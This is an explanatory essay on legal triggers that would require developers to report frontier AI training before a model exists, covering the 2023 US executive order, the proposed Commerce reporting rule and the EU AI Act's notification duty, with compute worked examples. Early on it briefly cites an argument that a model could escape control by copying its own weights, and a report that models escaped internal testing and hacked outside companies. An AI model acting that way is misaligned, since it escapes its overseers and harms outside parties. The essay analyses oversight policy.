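# Legal triggers for reporting frontier AI development before a model exists

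## What there is to report before a model exists, and the parts of a legal trigger

A reporting trigger is the event or state of mind that creates a legal duty to report. Under most laws on artificial intelligence, the developer, meaning the company or person that trains a model, must report only once the model exists or reaches the public. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in the United States and the European Union have also tried earlier triggers, based on a plan to train, knowledge that a model will cross a threshold, or the start of training. These earlier triggers are aimed at frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law defines these models differently, usually by the amount of computation used in training. Some older bodies of law, including export control, securities law, merger control and the safeguards that keep civilian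 nuclear material out of weapons, have long required reports of things that have not yet happened.

If a reporting duty starts only when a model is released, much of the risk arises before the duty does. By then the model has existed for weeks or months, and the developer's own staff may use it every day. A thief may have copied its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and lets anyone with enough chips run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that a powerful enough model could escape human control before training is complete, for instance by copying its own weights to outside machines. The paper is about a government-run project, but its argument applies no matter who owns the chips. Harm before release has also already occurred. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported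 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies.

When a reporting duty starts with a plan, there is no model to test yet, and the developer can truthfully report only what it expects. Drafters must therefore tie the duty to something that already exists, either in the developer's files or in the outside world.

### The stages of a frontier project

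A frontier project begins with small experiments. Researchers train models far smaller than the one they have in mind, change the design or the data, and extrapolate from the results to full size. They commonly track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining and that labs rarely share this kind of data. This stage leaves experiment logs, loss curves and a forecast, all on the developer's own machines. Its start is hard to identify because a large lab runs experiments all the time and AI agents now do part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a sense of how fast that part has grown. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its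 code and data, AI systems went from roughly 20% success in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

Someone at the company then has to ask for a budget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, notes that before training begins a developer may estimate, for its own budgeting, the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A budget request is therefore likely to contain a figure for compute, or a number of chips and weeks from which a reader can work it out. The board's minutes add a decision and a date. For a lawyer, these may be the best documents from the early period, because they record both what the company meant to do and what it expected to get.

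If the developer does not already have enough chips and electric power, contracts for them come next. Purchase orders, cloud leases and power agreements list quantities and delivery dates, and a second company holds a copy of each. Construction also leaves physical evidence, such as a building and its substation. Some of this is visible in aggregate; for example, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You calculates for the research group Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But capacity is weak evidence of a particular plan, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A developer that already has many chips can also start a training run without signing a new contract.

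Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. It produces electricity bills, scheduling records for the chips and saved copies of the half-trained model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed record, in which each company logs all its computing work in one database. The paper's sample entries give the type of work, the user, the kind of chip, the number of GPU-hours (each is one hour's work by one processor), the model and the data or training script. Such a log would settle whether a run took place, but it would not cover a run that has yet to start.

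Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning, which, in Kaplan's account, teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, among other things. Post-training produces more logs, as well as test results from a model that behaves roughly as it will for users. A developer can put one pretrained model through post-training several times, so a single pretraining run may lead to a family of models, some of which nobody outside the developer ever sees.

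Internal use is a developer's use of its own model before release or without any release. It can begin before training ends, and it leaves access lists and usage logs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". It also quotes OpenAI on a research team that used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

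Finally, release is public by nature, but even then the public learns little about how the model was developed. Developers know their training compute but seldom publish it, as Ritchie (2026) complains in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and researchers could not produce an estimate for half of the models she looked at.

With each stage, the evidence gets firmer but there is less time left to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". Training compute has an early determination time because a developer can estimate it in advance. Test results require a model, and effects on society can be measured only once the model is in use. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a law can hardly require action before the determination time of the quantity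 on which the duty depends.

### The parts of a trigger

A hypothetical rule might require a company that decides to train a model, and knows that training will take more than 10^26 operations, to send its compute estimate and security plan to a national agency within 30 days of the decision. The covered person is a company, the event is a decision, the state of mind is knowledge, and the threshold is 10^26 operations. The rule also sets a deadline, the content of the report and a recipient. Changing any one of these changes which projects the rule covers or when it applies to them.

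Bommasani and colleagues caution against using general measures of company size, such as headcount, to decide which developers a rule covers. Small firms can build influential models (they name the Chinese company DeepSeek), while a size test would include large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They also cite an earlier AI rule in New York, where firms decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them and widespread "null compliance" followed. A drafter can address that problem by also requiring reports from someone with less to hide, such as the owner of the data centre.

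The event has to be one that a court could date. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this difficulty about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. "Planning a model" has the same problem. A plan might begin with a researcher's memo, a board vote or the first non-refundable payment, and these can be months apart.

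Some designs avoid having to define when a plan begins by requiring reports on a schedule. Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report at regular intervals, say quarterly, and also whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms) grows by a set factor or a model shows a listed capability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between, for example, AI research, safety research and service to customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. The drawback of a schedule is delay, since a plan that the board adopts the day after one report goes unreported until the next.

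State of mind matters more for plans than for finished models, since before training there may be little else to base a trigger on. An intent test depends on what a person aims to do. A knowledge test depends on what a person knows about a present or future fact, or on what the law treats the person as knowing. Many knowledge tests include a "reason to know" standard, which treats a person as knowing whatever a reasonable person with the same facts would have concluded. Under that standard, an executive who leaves a forecast unopened may be treated the same as one who reads it. A developer can meet one test without meeting the other. It may intend to build a model above the threshold but doubt that the chips will arrive in time, or it may know that a run will cross the threshold without caring whether it does.

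A materiality test depends on whether a fact is important enough to its recipient, such as an investor. It has no fixed threshold, so companies can't avoid it by keeping a figure just below one, but each case requires judgement, which makes the test hard to apply with confidence.

Thresholds in the strict sense are cruder. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. A compute threshold is a stated amount of training compute. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, or on what someone forecasts it will be able to do. A threshold can also be an amount of money. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used a training cost of $100 million. The California study lists three strengths of compute as a measure: fairly authoritative methods of measuring it exist, developers can estimate it early, and those who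 run the computing facilities may be able to check it. But compute predicts risk poorly, and the study supports using it, if at all, only as a first filter that takes little effort to apply, and never alone.

Pretraining loss is a newer candidate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pause at each limit until they reach a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. By definition, pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much more capable after pretraining without changing its pretraining loss.

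The report's contents and recipient are best decided together, because a regulator can keep information confidential that a public register would expose. The report need not be about the model itself. For example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*), which concerns the development process more than the resulting model.

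### The compute formula and a worked example

Developers can estimate pretraining compute from two numbers that they choose in advance:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Some designs use only part of the model for any given token, in which case the formula uses the number of active parameters. The formula is a rule of thumb that omits some smaller calculations and all of post-training.

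Suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. Pretraining takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and expects 40% utilisation, meaning that 40% of peak speed goes into useful training work. Together the chips deliver 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so the run lasts 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

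| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The board approves the project and its budget |
| 1 September 2027 | Pretraining starts |
| 3 September 2027 | The run passes 10^25 operations |
| 29 September 2027 | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| 5 October 2027 | Pretraining ends |
| December 2027 | Internal use begins |
| February 2028 | The developer releases the model |

By 2026 standards this is a large model, but not an extraordinarily large one. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including post-training. A reply pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

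### Arguments for early notice

The clearest benefit of early reporting is time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that until recently governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them. He proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier runs and later, as risks grow, also submit an assessment covering expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. In the example, a notice at the board's vote would give an agency 184 days before pretraining starts and about nine months before staff begin to use the model. That is enough time to prepare tests and find people to run them, which a notice at release would not allow.

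How much an agency could do with the lead time depends on how good the forecast is. Hastings-Woodhouse stresses that new capabilities can surprise even the developers and may arrive in jumps, and she takes this as a reason to report early and often. For the same reason, we should expect a notice filed in March to leave out some of what the model can do in December.

The risk that someone steals the weights is a stronger argument for early reporting, because it does not depend on a forecast of the model's abilities. A later report cannot undo a theft, and better security takes time to build. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no company met level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At level 3, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A government that learns of a training run six months ahead can at least ask how the developer will protect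 the weights, and can offer help from its own security agencies.

A reporting duty that depends on release never arises if a developer keeps a model in-house permanently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of the most advanced systems' internal use appeared to be absent. Rules in California and the European Union have since touched on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues object that neither set of rules specifies what a developer should disclose. This gap matters more if developers hold back their best models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies think some unreleased models are too dangerous to release.

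Some developers accept part of this case. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* holds that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs. It offers figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute, with outside evaluators inside the company to monitor them. These figures measure work already under way and do not commit the company to announcing a particular run before it begins.

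### Arguments against it

Developers can object first that plans change. After a board approves a budget, chips may arrive late, a small experiment may disappoint, or a rival's release may make the design obsolete. Even an ordinary revision could take the project in the example below the threshold. If the team decides in June to train on 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, pretraining falls to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26, and the March notice describes a project that is no longer planned. A duty to correct earlier notices would fix the record, but it would also add paperwork and arguments over which revisions count.

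The objection from trade secrets is stronger, because an early report is the most useful to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues favour disclosure, but they grant that details of compute allocation could give rivals "knowledge of a new pre-training run well before release". They add that public news of a large shift of compute towards internal use could push rivals to speed up. They propose giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors and publishing only summaries, or publishing after a delay. This addresses most of the commercial concern as long as the agency can keep its files secure, but it also means that early notice would inform officials while the public learned little more than it knows now.

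The two sides are partly discussing different burdens. Charnock and colleagues take seriously the burden of repeatedly running complex tests on internal models, but a notice before training requires no such tests because there is no model to test yet. The developer must supply a forecast and a description of its safeguards. Belfield thinks this adds little work, because a frontier run already follows long planning and internal checks, and only a few companies attempt one, once or twice a year. His estimate assumes that frontier models will keep needing more compute, and he allows that better algorithms could weaken his whole scheme. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests that better algorithms have begun to do so. Lowering the threshold to catch such models would bring in more frequent runs and smaller developers, who would face a heavier burden than Belfield describes.

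False alarms are a bigger problem for the agency than for the developer. Bommasani and colleagues warn that systems for reporting accidents have sometimes used criteria so broad that they risk "drowning signal in noise", and they advise starting with a narrow set of reportable events. The warning applies even more to plans, because accidents have already happened, while a board may approve a project and later drop it. A drafter can reduce the number of reports about dropped projects by choosing a later event as the trigger, such as a signed chip contract or the start of pretraining. In the example, the agency would lose all 184 days of notice before the run if the trigger moved from the board's vote to the start of pretraining.

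## The 2023 US executive order and the reporting rule proposed under it

The US government has tried once to require companies to report plans to develop frontier AI. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot, on its own, put duties on a private company, so this one relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for the authority to require reports.

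### What section 4.2 required

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that works across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it is trained, which is presumably why the order covered "potential" models and used computing thresholds to identify them.

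The thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. They were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. A separate duty covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, defined as machines in a single data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Running at 40% of that peak, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 29 days. The duty applied whatever the cluster was meant to be used for.

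Developers had to report any "ongoing or planned activities" related to training, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A company with only a plan could describe the planned run and its security, but it would have no weights or test results to report.

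The reporting duty extended to companies that only intended to develop a model, but the interim threshold covered "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a company with only a plan has no such model. An official would probably have applied the threshold to the model the company meant to train, since otherwise the words about intent would have had no effect. However, a company that did not want to report could have argued that the threshold did not cover a model it had not yet trained.

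The word "demonstrating" suggests that intent must show in some outward way, such as a pitch to investors or an order for chips. A decision that nobody outside the company has seen arguably would not qualify. The order also set no limit on how far in the future the planned training could be. A start-up that announced in 2023 that it would train a giant model in 2027 would have been demonstrating intent four years early, perhaps before it had the money to try.

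### The survey of January 2024

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys of American industry, began with a mandatory survey. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. By September, major AI developers and computing providers had submitted their first responses, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

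In practice, the arrival of a survey triggered a company's duty. This avoids the "null compliance" seen under New York's earlier AI rule, because a company that has received the questions can't easily say they are meant for someone else. But the agency has to know whom to ask, so a survey works well for a handful of famous laboratories and badly for a new entrant that has kept its plans private, which is the case where the government would learn the most from early notice.

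### The proposed rule, step by step

In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing the one-off survey with a standing reporting duty, in a new section 702.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the proposal as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research and development". The Federal Register (2024) published the full text on 11 September.

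The reporting duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons": US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. Universities and non-profit laboratories would have been covered too. A foreign company training a model abroad would not have been covered, and on this wording neither would an American company's foreign-incorporated subsidiary.

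A covered person would have had to report if it engaged in either of two "applicable activities", or planned to do so within six months. One was conducting a training run using more than 10^26 operations. Under a note to the rule, developers would count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as in the usual formula for pretraining compute. The bureau left biological models, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

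The other reportable activity was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second. The bureau raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The order had covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the rule's text covered coming into possession of one, so a company that had owned its cluster for years might have had nothing to report until it added another.

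Under the proposed rule, reports would be due four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would begin with an email identifying any applicable activities planned for the next six months, so a notice on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions on the topics in the executive order, plus anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The rule set no deadline for sending these questions, but the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit a filing the bureau found incomplete and seven days to clarify an answer if asked, with extensions on request.

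Under the proposed rule, a company that reported an activity would have had to report any new activity, or affirm that there was none, in each of the next seven quarters. If a company reported a run in April and cancelled it in May, it would still have had to send the bureau up to seven affirmations, the last of them 21 months after the original notice. The affirmations would have let the bureau distinguish companies with nothing to report from those that had forgotten to report.

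The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying. If there were 15 of them, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which is little for a company able to pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

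The bureau also wrote that the threshold then exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so in 2024 the rule largely concerned future models. That has changed less than one might expect, since most of Anthropic's frontier models have stayed within the same threshold. The bureau expected to update its technical conditions as the technology advanced, and it might have had to lower the threshold rather than raise it to keep covering frontier models.

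### From open-ended intent to a six-month window

| | Executive Order 14110, interim terms | Proposed 15 CFR 702.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a future model | "Demonstrating an intent to develop" it | Planning to conduct the training run within six months |
| Compute threshold | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre | More than 10^20 operations a second, with no single-site condition |
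| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Four fixed dates a year |

The proposed rule's main improvement was a time window for planned training. The order had required a lawyer to decide whether a company's behaviour demonstrated an intent to develop a model, however far off that model was. With the window, the lawyer could ask the head of training what was scheduled up to a given date. The rule also applied the threshold to the training run instead of the finished model. This removed the awkward past tense in the order's threshold, because a company can plan a run of a certain size before any model exists.

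The window reduced the amount of warning the government would have received. For a run planned well in advance, the first notice would have come between three and six months before the start, depending on where the start fell between reporting dates. A company that planned more quickly could have started a run without giving any warning. If it approved a 35-day run on 16 April, started on 1 May and finished on 5 June, its next report would have been due on 15 July, 40 days after the run ended. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau said that reports would also cover activities during the previous quarter, so the government would still have learned of the run, but only after it had ended.

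The bureau invited public comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about this schedule. Monthly reports would shorten the gap between adopting a plan and reporting it, but would require more paperwork. A duty to report within days of adopting a plan would nearly close the gap, but it would depend on establishing when the plan was adopted, a problem the quarterly schedule largely avoids.

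The bureau also asked how it should collect and store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive". A file of every large American training run due in the next six months would interest rival companies and foreign intelligence services. Under the proposal, companies would send their first notices to an ordinary government email address. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose what they collect unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence, but this ban does not address the risk of theft.

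### When an idea becomes a plan

The rule defined a dozen terms, including "company" and "United States", but not "plans". Elsewhere in the document, the bureau described the duty as covering companies "having the intent to develop" a model within six months, as if planning and intending were the same. But a company can do one without the other. At one company, the head of research may intend to train a model that the board has not yet seen. At another, the finance department may have provisionally budgeted for a training run that the researchers no longer want. If intent is enough, the first company must report and the second perhaps does not have to. If a plan requires approval and money, the first company can wait for the board's vote.

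It is also unclear how confident a company had to be that a run would cross 10^26 operations. Suppose a team has two candidate designs on 15 April, one needing 8 × 10^25 operations and the other 1.2 × 10^26, and will choose between them in June after some small experiments. The text supports two readings of "plans". If it means the most likely outcome, and the team leans towards the smaller design, the team does not have to report. If it covers every option still under serious consideration, the team has to report in April.

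The proposed rule defined "knowledge" by reference to the export control regulations, but none of its duties used the word. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft in which the duty depended on what a company knew about a training run. The published rule did not say how certain a company had to be that a run would cross the threshold before it had to report. Requiring a report when a company considered it more likely than not that a run would cross the threshold would have settled most cases, though companies and officials could still have disagreed about the odds.

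It was similarly unclear what counted as a single run. The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including pretraining and later fine-tuning, but it did not specify whether developers should add the stages together. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does alone. This matters more now than it did in 2024 because developers do much of their work after pretraining.

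A cautious company could have reported whenever it was in doubt, but this would have created extra work. Although the first notice was only an email, it would have led to a set of detailed questions and then almost two years of quarterly filings.

### An industrial survey power as the legal basis

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to make sure that American industry could supply the country's defence. The Act lets the President, for example, put government contracts at the front of a manufacturer's queue or subsidise the production of scarce materials. It also lets the President require reports from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act, including for studies of whether industry can support the national defence. An executive order of 2012 had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on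 to the bureau.

The bureau therefore had to explain why a private company's plan to train a chatbot was a matter of industrial preparedness. It first pointed out that defence suppliers, such as makers of aircraft and missile launchers, already used AI models. The bureau said the government needed to know how many American companies were building or planning advanced models so that it could decide whether to stimulate their development. The government also needed information about reliability and security, because the armed forces could not depend on a model that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. Finally, it needed the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, because the defence industry should be ready for foreign adversaries who might use such models.

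The point about how many models are coming is the most persuasive argument for a duty to report plans. Counting future production is a normal purpose of an industrial survey, and the bureau's existing surveys ask about research, investment and competitive outlook, so questions about the future were not new. The argument from dangerous capabilities is weaker because the defence industry might have to prepare for nearly any hazard. If that is enough, it is hard to think of an industry that the power would not reach.

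The form of the duty was also unusual. A more typical survey is the one that the bureau and the Department of War announced in November 2026, according to a release carried by Newsroom America. It asks roughly 500 manufacturing entities what is holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defence supply chain. The AI rule would have asked perhaps 15 companies about their security and safety test results every quarter, with no end date. To a critic, this looks like regulating AI safety under another name, and Congress had passed no law telling the department to do that. A defender can answer that the rule would only have collected information. It would not have forbidden a training run, made a company wait for permission or set a safety standard for models.

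This dispute reflects a broader complaint about the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", helped by an ever wider definition of national defence. He mainly criticises subsidies, which cost far more than reporting requirements, but the worry about an elastic definition also applies to reporting, because the same definition determines what the government may ask.

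Congress has shown little sign of wanting to narrow the information power. A bill to overhaul the Act, H.R. 7688, would restrict when a president can give government contracts priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would bar using the information power to obtain sensitive personal data but would otherwise leave its scope largely unchanged. It would also create a subcommittee to study how technologies such as AI affect national defence, which fits the bureau's premise that AI belongs within the Act. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it is still some way from becoming law.

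As of 5 December 2026 the information power is in force, but it will expire on 11 December, along with most of the Act, unless Congress renews it. The authority lapsed for a time in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A temporary funding package then moved it to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The package became law on 2 September, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump has since used the Act to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in October in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 2031. A reporting duty that depends on this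 power would need Congress to keep renewing it, and a lapse could fall on a quarterly reporting date, as the one in October 2025 might have done.

### The Senate bill of December 2024

A statute written for AI would have avoided the argument about stretching an old power to cover AI. Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed one on 19 December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would not have kept the duty to report plans.

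The bill would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. Owners of large data centres would have had to tell the office the location and ownership of each one. Developers would have had to follow standards for safety testing and cybersecurity and report on how they applied them. Anyone wanting to deploy a covered model would have had to evaluate it first and send the office the results. The office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its deployment. This power to prohibit deployment was much stronger than anything in the bureau's rule, but it would have applied much later. The bill defined deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so internal use would not have required notice.

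The bill came closest to covering planning in its definition of a developer, which included a person "taking steps to initiate a training run". Such a person might have had to report on cybersecurity before the run began, depending on the timetable that the Secretary of Commerce set, but those steps come well after the decision to have a run. A planned model also did not meet the definition of a covered model, which had to be one that "is trained" with more than 10^26 operations and "is accessible to users in the United States". The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025, at the end of the Congress in which the senators introduced it.

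### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. In a further order that month, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review immediately every action that agencies had taken under the revoked one. The reporting rule was still a proposal, and the department never finalized it. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule had two main foundations, the executive order and the Defense Production Act, and the revocation removed the first. No company ever had to file a quarterly notice or had a final rule to challenge in court, so the dispute over the survey power remains unsettled.

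The Commerce Department has held this power by delegation since 2012, so the power did not depend on Executive Order 14110. A president could use it to order another AI survey, or propose a similar rule, for as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. Federal policy has since moved towards finished models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving the government an early look at powerful new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. A preview lets officials examine an existing model but gives them no notice of a training run that a company plans to start in six months.

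## The EU AI Act: notice once it is known that a model will cross the threshold

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, about certain large models. This duty can begin before training does, because it depends on when a developer knows that a model will cross a compute threshold. A similar rule that the United States proposed and dropped used quarterly dates and a six-month window instead.

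### A presumption and a two-week deadline

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these before training, so a planned model's classification depends on the article's presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. This threshold is a tenth of the American one and a twelfth of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the worked example. Providers, the Act's word for developers that market their models, must test the models in this class, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

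Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Without the quoted words, the Commission would get very little warning. The chips in the example reach 10^25 operations within three days of the start on 1 September, so notice would not be due until 17 September, when the run would be almost half finished.

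Recital 112 gives the reasoning behind the knowledge test. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but imposes no duties. According to the recital, as worded on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, anticipate a model's arrival on the market. It matters most for open-source models, because a provider can do little about a model's risks once anyone can download it.

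The premise that a developer can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold is sound for pretraining, since the developer has to reserve the chips. It is less sound for post-training, which a team may extend after seeing early results. The recital refers only to knowledge before training is completed, but the Commission moved the date earlier, to before training begins.

### Estimating compute before the run

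The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) state that providers should estimate their total training compute before starting the large pretraining run, since they plan and allocate compute before then. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should track actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

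A provider may estimate in any reasonable way, and the guidelines describe two. One is the formula already used for the worked example, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Both methods give the same total for the example's figures. All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce the total by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

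As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Testing and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
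| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Experiments that contribute only through the lessons researchers draw from them |
| | Training a larger "parent" model for distillation, in which a new model learns from the parent |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |

The guidelines thus add the stages of training together, while the American proposal left open whether to do so. Suppose a developer expects to spend 8 × 10^24 operations on pretraining and 1 × 10^24 on post-training. The total of 9 × 10^24 requires no notice. If the team decides halfway through to triple the post-training, the expected total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the two-week notice period begins, although neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

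The exclusion for distillation is more generous. If a developer trains a very large model, keeps it in-house and distils it into a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. The large model would itself be over the threshold, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market.

Providers need only estimate compute to within 30%, in their best judgement. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 for a run that ends at 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines tie the first notice to the estimated value, not the top of its range, so this provider could start training without notifying but would have to monitor the running total. It should also document its assumptions and uncertainties, which would help an investigator distinguish an honest error from a deliberate underestimate.

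The guidelines give no procedure for withdrawing a notice if the estimate later falls because the project shrinks or the board cancels it. Leaving an outdated notice on file does little harm to the provider, but the AI Office may prepare for models that are never built.

The notice can be short. It should mainly contain the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider reached it. It need not include the planned start date, although the AI Office can ask for more and encourages informal contact during training. The American bureau, by contrast, would have followed its first email with questions about security and test results.

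A company can also owe a notice for modifying someone else's model. The European Commission considers a company the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original had high-impact capabilities, the Commission presumes that the modified model has them too, and the company must give notice once it is known that the modification will be that large. For the example model, notice would be due for a modification using more than 4 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the Commission's threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

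### Who has to know, and how certain they must be

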